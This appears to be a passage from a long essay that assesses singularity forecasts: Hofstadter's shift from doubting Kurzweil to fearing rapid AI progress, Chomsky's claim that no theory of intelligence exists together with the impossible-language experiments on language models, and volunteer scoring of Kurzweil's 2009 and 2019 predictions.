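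He therefore invited Kurzweil and Moravec to Stanford on 1 April 2000 to debate whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The announcement, which Engelbart (2000) forwarded to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, describes the books as "not the works of crackpots" but their scenarios as "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking". The Foresight Institute's notice about the recording, *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, repeats the question put to the panel: "Reasonable fact or complete fiction?" Kevin Kelly, who was on the panel, recalls in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that the question was serious, despite the date.

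The panel disagreed mostly about speed. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, was highly sceptical of Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts. He compared AI with fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without a good enough theory. John Koza, who evolved computer programs by a kind of artificial selection, thought that evolving anything like a human mind would take vastly more computing power than his own experiments. Kurzweil replied that a program only has to learn a skill once, because people can then copy it as often as they like. He also claimed that something like Moore's law applied to software. When Holland asked him about this, he mentioned only better development tools, which was weak support for such an important claim. (The production-planning example he used against Modis in 2012 was much better.)

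According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, nobody on the panel seemed to doubt that intelligent machines would eventually be possible. Hofstadter admitted that this was partly because he hadn't invited any serious naysayers, so the panel's agreement is very weak evidence that such machines are possible. Its disagreement about timing is more informative, because people who shared Kurzweil's basic assumptions still didn't accept his dates.

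Moravec's talk, transcribed as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, closely mixes solid and doubtful claims. He reported that in 1979 a robot cart at Stanford had taken about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. Computers had since reached a thousand MIPS (a billion instructions per second), enough for a robot to build detailed three-dimensional maps. He then said that a thousand MIPS was about equivalent to a guppy's brain. Unlike the computer's speed, this equivalence is not a measurement, since it depends on replacing a few hundred neurons at a time with the most efficient code that does the same job. Moravec acknowledged that Kurzweil's method, which simulates individual neurons, would need a larger number. He forecast robots at the level of a lizard, then a mouse, and eventually machines that could reason, over thirty or forty years. He did call two of his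 robots fantasy designs, which gave attentive listeners some help in separating the speculation from the results.

### The 2006 talk and the 2007 interview

In May 2006 Hofstadter criticised Kurzweil's ideas at the first Singularity Summit, also at Stanford. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the conference's founders as Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and MIRI itself, a research institute concerned with advanced AI. A blogger who attended wrote in *Is the singularity near?* (2006) that Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The blogger called Kurzweil perhaps the most rigorous speaker apart from the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, but couldn't see much science in Kurzweil's ideas.

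Another blog post, *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, summarises the talk as sceptical about the short timescales, the promise of immortality and the "hockey-stick" curves. It adds that Hofstadter was worried because mainstream scientists weren't taking the core ideas seriously. This was also a criticism of the sceptics, because experts who only laugh at an idea that might be right and would matter enormously leave the public no better informed than the enthusiasts do.

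People usually quote Hofstadter's remark from a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, in which he said that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books were "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas" and compared them to good food blended with dog excrement. He found the rubbish and the good ideas hard to separate because Kurzweil and Moravec were smart. He said he had got involved in a world he found unsavoury in many ways because he thought their suggestions were very confusing.

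Someone called Kelly, presumably Kevin Kelly, asked Hofstadter why he had left the singularity out of *I Am a Strange Loop*. Hofstadter answered that it "sort of disgusts me" and that he didn't want to deal with science-fiction scenarios. He said his book was about what a human being is, and that he was writing for people alive at the time. He conceded that in thirty years everyone might be software and his questions might all be invalid, but said that AI at that level didn't seem to be coming soon.

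Hofstadter's forecast was much less precise than Kurzweil's. He gave no date or probability, and he didn't say what a machine would have to do to change his mind. Readers could tell that a well-informed man found Kurzweil's timetable implausible, but not how unlikely he thought it was.

### Doubt and distaste in 2008

A year later, another interviewer asked Hofstadter whether he was disappointed by thirty years of slow progress in AI. In the excerpt reprinted by Rough Type, he said he would have been "extremely upset" if researchers had come anywhere close to human intelligence, because he would have feared that human minds were not deep and lost respect for humanity. He supposed that AI would arrive eventually, but didn't want to be around when it did. He enjoyed laughing at the inflexibility of the programs he and his students designed, because it reminded him how subtle the mind is.

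In his answer, Hofstadter said that AI had a very long way to go, citing the poor performance of programs he knew well, and that he hoped it would stay that way. When an expert expects what he hopes for, we should give his forecast somewhat less weight, even if he is honest, because he has less reason to look for evidence against it. Kurzweil has the same problem in the opposite direction, because he hopes to live for ever. Hofstadter was unusually open about his hopes, so readers can at least allow for them.

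The programs were also a limited sample. Hofstadter's group wrote them by hand, while much of the field was moving to statistical methods that learn from large amounts of data, so their slow progress was weak evidence of how far a different method might get. A commenter at The New Atlantis compared him with the older Einstein, who worked in stubborn isolation on the really hard problems and failed, and added that Hofstadter "may be an outsider now, but once he was an insider". Being an outsider can help a researcher see weaknesses that a whole field ignores.

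According to Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, Hofstadter also said in the interview that if Kurzweil's ideas came true, it "certainly would spell the end of human life". He already feared this in 2008, but he was calm because he thought it was far away.

### What he said in June 2023

In *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 episode of her podcast *Getting2Alpha*, Kim asked Hofstadter which ideas from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* mattered most for people now entering AI. He ended up describing how his beliefs had collapsed. He had learned about computers around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. He saw AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid, and he thought it would take hundreds of years to get anywhere near a human mind. Even then, he pictured machines approaching the human level from below and never passing it.

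Hofstadter listed the advances that changed his mind. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and later programs beat some of the best Go players. Translation improved, then programs began to answer difficult questions intelligibly and even to write poetry. Deep Blue won in 1997, ten years before the *American Scientist* interview, so its victory can't have been enough by itself to change his mind. He described results accumulating faster and faster in tasks he had believed computers shouldn't be able to do.

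ChatGPT and GPT-4 affected him most because they use language, and he had long had a test for whether a program's words mean anything. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that produced grammatical sentences by choosing words at random. He decided that its words meant nothing because they didn't refer to anything in the world. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he argued that symbols acquire meaning when they correspond to real things systematically and consistently. By 2023 he thought that chatbots mostly passed this test, though they still produced nonsense. He had seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. He reasoned from meaning to ideas, then to thinking, and then to "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew where on it we were.

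The first step is reasonable if we accept his definition of meaning, but the last is much more doubtful, because a system might use words accurately without experiencing anything. His forecast doesn't depend on that last step, since a machine could outdo people at science without being conscious.

Hofstadter was also surprised that such systems are "feed-forward", meaning that signals pass through the network in only one direction. He had built his theory of the self on loops and hadn't expected deep thinking to come from a network without any. He concluded that the human mind might be less complex than he had imagined. But a language model does have a loop of a kind. It produces a word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and processes the whole text again to produce the next one. We don't know whether this loop has the same function as those in a brain, so we can infer less about the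 mind from the success of language models than he suggested.

In the June 2023 podcast, Hofstadter was very unsure when machines would eclipse humanity. Part of him said five years, part of him said twenty, and part of him had no idea. Even the five-year period doesn't end until June 2028. His estimates of machine speed also varied widely. He first suggested that GPT-4 might do in one second what took him an hour, which would make it 3,600 times faster, and a few minutes later he said that such systems were a billion times faster.

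Hofstadter was more definite about what he feared. He thought it conceivable that the machines would destroy humanity, and that even if they didn't, they would become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches and we would be very small beside them. He could have accepted this if it had taken hundreds of years, but it was happening in a few. When Kim passed on a question about whether anything in history had similarly terrified smart people, he immediately answered "Fire", and he thought we might already have set the forest alight.

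He also said that he felt inferior, and that people almost seemed to deserve their eclipse because they forget and contradict themselves. This follows from his view in 2008 that if AI came quickly, human minds couldn't be very deep, since AI now seemed to be coming quickly. I think that belief, which he kept when he changed his mind about the pace of AI, is the weak point. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining an enormous number of positions, which doesn't show that Kasparov's way of playing was shallow.

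### The essay of July 2023

A few weeks later Hofstadter published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI". Someone had asked GPT-4 to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote his most famous book. He found the result vague and nothing like him, and he argued against letting such systems do people's writing for them.

In the podcast, Hofstadter says that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* grew out of a 32-page letter to a friend, written in a library in Colorado. He later typed the word "fugue" above a dialogue for fun, which gave him the idea of writing dialogues shaped like Bach's music. He added the Escher pictures after his father asked why there weren't more illustrations.

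The essay is compatible with the podcast, in which Hofstadter said that chatbots still made too many mistakes for anyone to call them more intelligent than people. The essay is about how well one of them wrote in 2023, while his fear was about how quickly they were improving. He was a much better judge of the writing than of the rate of improvement, because nobody knows more than he does about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, whereas plenty of people knew at least as much as he did about how fast language models would improve.

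### How much one expert's alarm is worth

People who already worried about AI welcomed the podcast. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Hofstadter's beliefs now resembled those of many people who work on the risk of human extinction from AI. The columnist David Brooks wrote in the *New York Times* that he believed in the limits of AI much less fervently than he had a week before. *Douglas Hofstadter, LLMs and self-referentiality* (Clark, 2026), a post on a mailing list for futurists, said that recent progress had shown many ideas in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* to be wrong. Clark guessed that even Hofstadter would now admit this.

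The case for taking Hofstadter's reversal seriously is that he hated the conclusion and had a reputation and a theory of the mind to protect. He also named the achievements that changed his mind, so others can examine them.

A sceptic can reply that Hofstadter ran no experiment and that anyone could have seen the same chatbots. The more likely his reversal was even if human-level machines are still far away, the weaker it is as evidence that they are near. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a scientist like him has a 30% chance of reversing his view if the machines are near and a 10% chance if they aren't. Someone who previously thought there was a 20% chance that they were near should then raise it to about 43%. But ChatGPT startled many people, and it might have startled Hofstadter almost as much in either case. If the two chances are 30% and 25%, the 20% rises only to about 23%. Nobody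 knows the true figures, but I think the second pair is closer, because fluent conversation was the kind of achievement that would impress him.

Hofstadter's alarm isn't fully independent of other people's either. In the podcast he cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that part of him regretted his life's work. If Hinton's worry contributed to Hofstadter's, counting the two as independent evidence exaggerates its strength. Surveys of many experts reduce the effect of one person's temperament, but those experts can also influence one another.

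Hofstadter's record as a forecaster doesn't inspire much confidence. Writing after Deep Blue's success, the computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes a prediction from Hofstadter's 1979 book in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. It said that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis remembers finding this far-fetched even in 1979. Hofstadter had assumed that playing chess at the highest level requires a whole mind. He may have made a similar mistake about language, either by thinking it required more than it does, which made him too calm in 2008, or by taking fluent text as a sign of a mind, which made him too frightened in 2023.

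### What is left of the criticism

The table compares what he said in the two periods.

| Claim | 2000–2008 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could match human minds in principle | Accepted | Accepted |
| They will do so soon | Doubted | Possibly within 5 or 20 years |
| They will go far beyond us | Never imagined it, by his later account | May well happen very soon |
| People will become immortal | Doubted | Not discussed |
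| The prospect is welcome | No, "too alien" | No, "terrifying" |
| Kurzweil's and Moravec's books mix good ideas with rubbish | Yes | Not discussed |

Hofstadter withdrew his estimate of how far away AI was, and with it his best-known reason for doubting Kurzweil's dates. Anyone who cites the 2007 interview as evidence that AI is far away is citing an opinion he has given up. This doesn't vindicate Kurzweil's method, however, and he could turn out to be right about the date but wrong about the route. Moravec told the Stanford audience that Kurzweil's favoured route to machine intelligence was reverse-engineering the brain. The systems that alarmed Hofstadter learned from huge amounts of text, and their performance convinced him, rather than a curve of computing power.

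Hofstadter's change of view doesn't weaken the complaint that the books mix good ideas with rubbish, because that complaint never depended on the predicted date. If anything, the change makes the complaint more important. In 2023 he took seriously a timescale he had doubted in 2007. If even he couldn't reliably sort the claims by how plausible they sounded, ordinary readers can't be expected to, so they need the author to say what each claim is based on.

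In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter himself had given his chess forecast as an answer to a question and labelled the answer "Speculation". When Deep Blue disproved the forecast, readers could see that his guess had been wrong, and they had no reason to trust his explanation of Gödel's theorem any less.

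## Chomsky's argument that no theory of intelligence exists

Chomsky thinks nobody understands what intelligence is, so nobody can be close to building a machine that has more of it than people do. If engineers must understand intelligence before they can produce it, his objection counts against Good and Vinge as much as against Kurzweil, because it doesn't depend on milestones, growth curves or the way forecasters write.

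### The argument of 2013

Chomsky made the argument in his interview with Danaylov, which appeared under the title "The Singularity is Science Fiction!" Danaylov says the conversation started late and felt rushed, and Chomsky didn't set out his reasoning in order. It seems to go like this:

1. A program is a theory.
2. People should judge a theory by the understanding it gives.
3. Existing programs give none.
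4. An intelligent machine would need a program that is a theory of being smart.
5. Such a theory is "eons away".
6. So intelligent machines, and any singularity that depends on them, are very far off too.

Chomsky never stated the fourth step. Without it, the lack of a theory of intelligence is evidence about the state of psychology, and we can't use it to predict when intelligent machines will arrive.

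Chomsky talked about Deep Blue and another IBM machine, Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Danaylov summarises his opinion of both as "little more than PR". *Fair play for machines* (2013), a blogger's reply to the interview, reports him as saying that such projects had perhaps taught people something about computer engineering, but almost nothing about thought. He later told an interviewer, whom Truthdig quotes, that a chess program has "no intellectual interest". In his account, a hundred grandmasters spend years working out what to play in all sorts of positions, and the resulting program beats one grandmaster who has half an hour to think. He said he would be interested in a machine that could do anything like the creative things every four-year-old does.

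That description of chess programs is out of date. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of chess, with no knowledge from grandmasters, and it became stronger than the best conventional program by playing against itself. Chomsky could still ask what anybody had learned about thinking. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reported that they could detect familiar chess ideas, such as king safety, in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network. Such a program can therefore provide some insight, but only after people have studied it.

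Chomsky also cited Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". *Fair play for machines* rightly objects that Turing wanted to replace a vague question with a test, not dismiss the subject. Turing expected people to speak of thinking machines by the end of the century. The blogger still agrees with Chomsky that the singularity is science fiction.

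### Prediction and understanding

Chomsky had explained what he meant by understanding a year earlier, in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, an interview with Katz (2012) for *The Atlantic*. Katz asked him about a 2011 MIT symposium where he had criticised AI researchers for using statistics to find regularities in masses of data. Chomsky imagined replacing the physics department with a huge computer that analyses endless video of what happens outside the window and predicts what will happen next. He said its predictions would be much better than the physicists', but wouldn't give the kind of understanding that science has sought since Galileo, who learned more from imaginary frictionless planes than he could have from measuring everything in sight.

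This is a good argument about science, but it weakens Chomsky's argument about machines. If a computer with no theory can predict events better than physicists can, then good performance doesn't require understanding, and a machine might reach human-level performance without it.

Chomsky's other example was the weather, which people have since tried to predict in this way. In 2023 DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a network trained on past weather, was more accurate than the leading European physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures. Its designers didn't program the equations of the atmosphere into it, but they trained it on a reconstruction of past weather that meteorologists had made with a physical model, so it still relied on the science of weather. Chatbots depend on human understanding in a similar way, because they learn from text by people who understood their subjects.

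Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, answered Chomsky's symposium remarks in the essay "On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning". According to Katz's summary, Norvig defended statistical models and said that AI's idea of progress isn't far from that of other sciences. Norvig agreed that engineering success isn't the goal of science, but took it as evidence that a model has got something right. He also thought that language, as a product of evolution and history, is too irregular for a few elegant principles to capture.

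In one example, Norvig challenged Chomsky's 1957 claim that any statistical model would have to treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse as equally remote from English, since neither had ever occurred. Norvig cited the computer scientist Fernando Pereira, who had trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text and found that it gave the grammatical version a probability about 200,000 times higher. This result refutes Chomsky's claim, but it doesn't explain why English speakers accept one order and reject the other, which is what Chomsky wants a theory to do.

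### Is a program a theory?

The idea that a program is a theory fits programs that people write by hand. Deep Blue's programmers had to decide how much an exposed king should count against a player, and a chess expert could read their decision and disagree with it. With a trained network, by contrast, engineers write code that defines the network and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors, but nobody chooses the numbers individually. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, quote Geoffrey Hinton's explanation of why such a network can't give reasons for recognising a pedestrian. If there were simple rules for doing it, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

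Chomsky could answer that the finished network is still a theory, though one that nobody can read. But then people could have a theory of being smart without understanding it, so scientists' inability to explain intelligence would no longer show that engineers can't build it.

Chomsky's claim that existing programs give no insight is too strong, though not by much. Futrell and Mahowald, who study language and computation, don't think language models replace linguistic theory, but they do think linguists can learn from them. One of their examples concerns a favourite subject of Chomsky's, that grammar depends on structure and not on the order of words. To turn "The eagles that can fly will swim" into a question, English speakers move "will", the main clause's verb, to the front. Moving the first verb would give "Can the eagles that fly will swim?" In 2018 researchers found that networks trained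 to form questions tended to learn the wrong rule, which was to move the first verb. In 2025 another group used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned to move the main clause's verb.

This suggests that a learner can arrive at a structural rule without having it built in, if the training objective is suitable. The insight is modest, and the researchers needed linguists' concepts to find it, but it concerns what Chomsky studies and came from experiments on language models.

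### Evolution had no theory either

The philosopher David Chalmers has an argument that bears directly on Chomsky's unstated step. He presented it in a 2010 paper on the singularity:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something prevents it.

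Evolution doesn't understand anything, so the first premise alone shows that intelligence can arise without a theory of intelligence. The second premise is more open to dispute. Chalmers supports it by arguing that people, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

*The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) answers 26 commentaries on Chalmers's earlier paper on the singularity. In one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected, much as Chomsky does, that designing a mind greater than our own would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that engineers could copy a brain in physical detail without much theory, then learn the theory by experimenting on the copy. He added that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one.

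Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that people could reproduce anything as complex as evolution in a reasonable time. Chalmers answered that they need only reproduce a process that is similar in the relevant ways, but he admitted that he had no conclusive argument. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised another problem. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how hard it was must live on such a planet, so the fact that it happened here tells us little about how easy it is. Chalmers thought that the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses was some evidence that it isn't so hard, since our being here to ask the question doesn't explain it. But he decided to give the argument from evolution a secondary role and to rely mainly on copying the brain.

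Chomsky had already raised a problem with that route in his conversation with Katz. Biologists have a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, but they still couldn't predict what the worm would do. Chalmers allows time for such difficulties. He expects people to simulate cells and their connections very well by the end of this century, then adds a second century for any structure they have missed and a third for the body and its surroundings. He concedes that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". His argument makes human-level machines plausible in principle, but a three-century timescale doesn't support a forecast of 2045.

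The history of technology suggests that some machines require a theory first and others don't. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of such engines 112 years later. But nobody could have invented the atomic bomb without nuclear physics. Chomsky told Katz that MIT taught its engineers practical tricks in the 1950s and basic science by the 1960s, because science had by then become useful to engineers. Trial and error works best when each attempt takes few resources and it's easy to tell whether one is better than the last. Training a language model meets the second condition especially well, since a computer can measure after every step how well the model predicts text. Futrell and Mahowald consider it self-evident that the large models have mastered normal language use, and the models reached that level without anyone first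 producing the theory Chomsky asked for.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a Microsoft co-founder who had funded a large brain research institute, made a more careful version of Chomsky's argument in October 2011. In an article for *Technology Review*, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves said that a singularity needs better software as well as faster hardware, and that better software requires a scientific understanding of human thought. They argued that this understanding doesn't grow exponentially, because the further scientists go in studying a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

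In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) began by complaining that Allen had adapted the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book, apparently without reading it, and had cited only his 2001 essay. Kurzweil said he had written the book to answer objections such as the claim that the brain is too complicated.

Kurzweil then used the genome to set a limit on how complicated the brain's design can be. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the total is six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and he estimated that it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concern the brain. That leaves 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, which is smaller than many commercial programs. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, or about 500,000 for every bit. The genome therefore can't specify them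 one by one, and most of the brain's detail must come from repeated patterns and from learning.

The genome's small size is a good reason to think that the brain's design is simpler than the finished brain, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to discover. A file of 200 million bits can have 2^200,000,000 different contents, and knowing that the right one is short isn't enough to find it. The genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry turns the letters into tissue, and the 25 million bytes don't describe that chemistry. Finally, Allen's claim was about how fast scientists come to understand the brain, and a limit on the size of its design doesn't determine that speed.

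Language models partly support Kurzweil's distinction between design and learning. A few hundred lines of code can define a network like GPT-2, an early language model, while training sets the values of its more than 100 million parameters. But nobody reverse-engineered the brain to build these models, so their success bypasses the dispute. Kurzweil was wrong insofar as he expected reverse-engineering to come first, as was Allen insofar as he thought software progress had to wait for brain science.

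### Can anyone give a date without a theory?

Chomsky's argument conflates two claims. The first is that nobody can build an intelligent machine without a theory of intelligence. Evolution refutes this as a general rule, since it produced intelligence without a theory, and the success of trained networks makes it doubtful that human engineers need one. The second claim, that nobody can justify a date for such a machine without a theory, is much easier to defend.

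People can sometimes predict things they don't understand. Babylonian astronomers had no theory of gravity, but they could forecast eclipses because they had records of many earlier ones and had noticed a cycle of about 18 years. Forecasters can't predict a singularity this way, because there are no earlier singularities from which to find a cycle.

AI developers have found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as they use more computing power to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It needed no theory of intelligence to do this, but it was forecasting a score on a text-prediction task, and nobody knows what score a machine would need before it could replace a scientist. Kurzweil's forecasts of calculations per second have the same problem. As Allen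 and Greaves said, a singularity by 2045 would need breakthroughs that nobody can foresee and that no law of accelerating returns could guarantee.

Chomsky's "eons away" is also a forecast, and he had no theory to justify it. If nobody knows what intelligence requires, it might not require much, so we should consider early dates as well as late ones. Chomsky could reasonably say that Kurzweil couldn't know the singularity would happen by 2045, but he had no basis for ruling it out.

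### The 2023 essay

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Chomsky returned to the subject in a *New York Times* essay with the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. Bove (2023), in *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are ‘marvels of machine learning’*, quotes them as saying that programs like ChatGPT are stuck in a "prehuman or nonhuman phase of cognitive evolution". They argued that a chatbot can describe and predict but can't explain, because explaining something means saying what could and could not be the case. Chomsky had a stroke in June 2023 that left him with difficulty speaking, his wife told a Brazilian newspaper a year later, and he doesn't seem to have commented publicly on AI since.

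The essay claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", which researchers could test. Chomsky has long held that children are born with a "universal grammar", which limits the languages they can learn in the normal way. An impossible language breaks those limits, for instance by changing the third word of a sentence, whatever it is, to negate the sentence. Chomsky told Katz that adults can work out such a rule, but apparently as a puzzle, without using the brain's usual language areas.

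### Teaching impossible languages to machines

The online version of the essay linked to a 2020 paper by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, which found that an older type of network could learn grammatical agreement even from partly reversed sentences. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran the first extensive test with a network of ChatGPT's general type. They started with English text meant to approximate the amount of language a child encounters, and altered it by rule to create a range of impossible languages. They trained new copies of GPT-2 on each language, five times with different random starting points, and compared them with copies trained on ordinary or nearly ordinary English.

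Their main measure was perplexity. If a model assigns probability p to the actual next word, that word's surprisal is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal, so a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

The English models had the lowest perplexity. Randomly shuffled sentences were the hardest, followed by a language in which all sentences of the same length had the same scrambled order. Reversed sentences were only slightly harder than English, as were languages with a counting rule, which put the marker for a singular or plural verb four words, or four word-pieces, after the verb instead of right after it. On a closer test, GPT-2 learned to predict the marker in the right place, but less well than in the English-like version. Kallini and colleagues concluded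 that the essay's claim was wrong. They suggested that GPT-2 learns a language more easily when words that help predict one another are close together, as they usually are in real languages.

They also examined the networks' internal activity by taking a sentence with a singular subject, replacing part of the activity it produced with activity from a sentence with a plural subject, and checking whether the predicted marker changed. The networks tracked the subject in much the same way whether the rule was natural or based on counting, although the natural rule took less training. This similarity arguably supports Chomsky, because people seem to handle the two kinds of rule with different parts of the brain. The comparison with people is imperfect, since each network had been trained on only one language.

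In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) defended the claim that the essay had based on their work. They argued that any learner would find the shuffled languages hard, because the random shuffles have no word order to learn and the fixed shuffles amount to a separate scrambled language for every sentence length. Language models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, and Bowers and Mitchell consider this enough to show that the models don't learn as people do. In *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, Hunter made the related objection that putting a marker right after the verb and putting it four words later are both rules about position. A test of Chomsky's idea would need the natural language to have a rule about phrases.

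Experiments with other languages gave mixed results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, found that language models' preferences in a multilingual test partly matched human ones. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages, from Danish to Hebrew, and on six impossible versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. GPT-2 did better on most of the languages when the first and third words of every sentence were swapped. Italian and Russian were harder than every impossible version of the other seven languages. Ziv and colleagues used different training settings from Kallini's group and acknowledge that this might explain some of the disagreement, which would mean that the preference for real languages isn't very robust.

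Part of the disagreement may come from confusing how fast a network learns with how well it eventually performs. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) built artificial languages by interleaving several independent sequences, so that each symbol depended only on symbols further back and the last few gave no information about the next. GPT-2 took longer to learn these languages than versions with the sequences placed end to end, and longer still as the distance between dependent symbols grew. But its final error was always within 1% of the lowest possible. These languages had only six symbols, so they are very different from English.

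All these experiments used small models. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated Kallini's comparison using models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher the perplexity was for each impossible language than for its English control.

| Impossible language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
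| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Reversed after a random point | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32% | 13% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the meaning is recoverable, which would bring the evidence closer to Chomsky's claim. There are two reasons for caution. The larger models had already trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, so they were adapting to altered English rather than learning a language from scratch. Also, for the fixed shuffle, the gap shrinks in bits but not in proportion. GPT-2's average surprisal rises from 4.54 bits to 5.20, an increase of 15%, while the largest Qwen model's rises from 1.30 bits to 1.53, an increase of 17%. For the late verb marker, the percentage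 increase does shrink, from 9% to 1%.

The claim of "equal facility" is therefore false for some impossible languages and roughly true for others, but it has little to do with the singularity. The experiments test whether language models learn as children do, and a machine doesn't have to resemble a child to outperform adults at research. A machine that can learn languages children can't is a more general learner, so this ability gives little reason to expect less of it.

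The debate may matter more for timing. Bowers and Mitchell point out that language models need many orders of magnitude more text than children do, and they attribute this to the models' lack of inborn human biases. If they are right, progress could slow in fields where data are scarce and experiments are expensive. Chomsky's side would then have a reason to expect delay even if engineers don't need a theory of intelligence first.

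## How dated predictions turned out

Kurzweil, Vinge and Modis all published forecasts with dates, and many of those dates have passed. A fair comparison applies the same rule to all of them. *Assessing Kurzweil* includes a good one in the instructions for volunteers who marked Kurzweil's predictions. Under that rule, a prediction counts as correct only if someone who believed it when it was made could have used it to do better than someone who didn't. A prediction that fits events in a way nobody could have guessed beforehand doesn't count.

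### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes daily life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010 a blogger listed seven of the predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 and that 102 were entirely or essentially correct, as the science journalist John Rennie recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

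Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wanted an outside opinion on Ray Kurzweil's predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes how he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. They made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers chose which statements to assess, which makes their results less reliable. For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong recruited 34 volunteers, who made about 3,000 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

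| Who judged | Year predicted | Number of predictions | True or nearly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

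Different deadlines explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's count and the volunteers'. By "essentially correct" he meant that a prediction would probably come true within a year or two, and Armstrong allowed him the same two years by asking whether each statement was true by 2011. Doubtful cases don't explain the gap either, because counting every assessment that the nine volunteers marked "cannot decide" in Kurzweil's favor would bring him to 53%.

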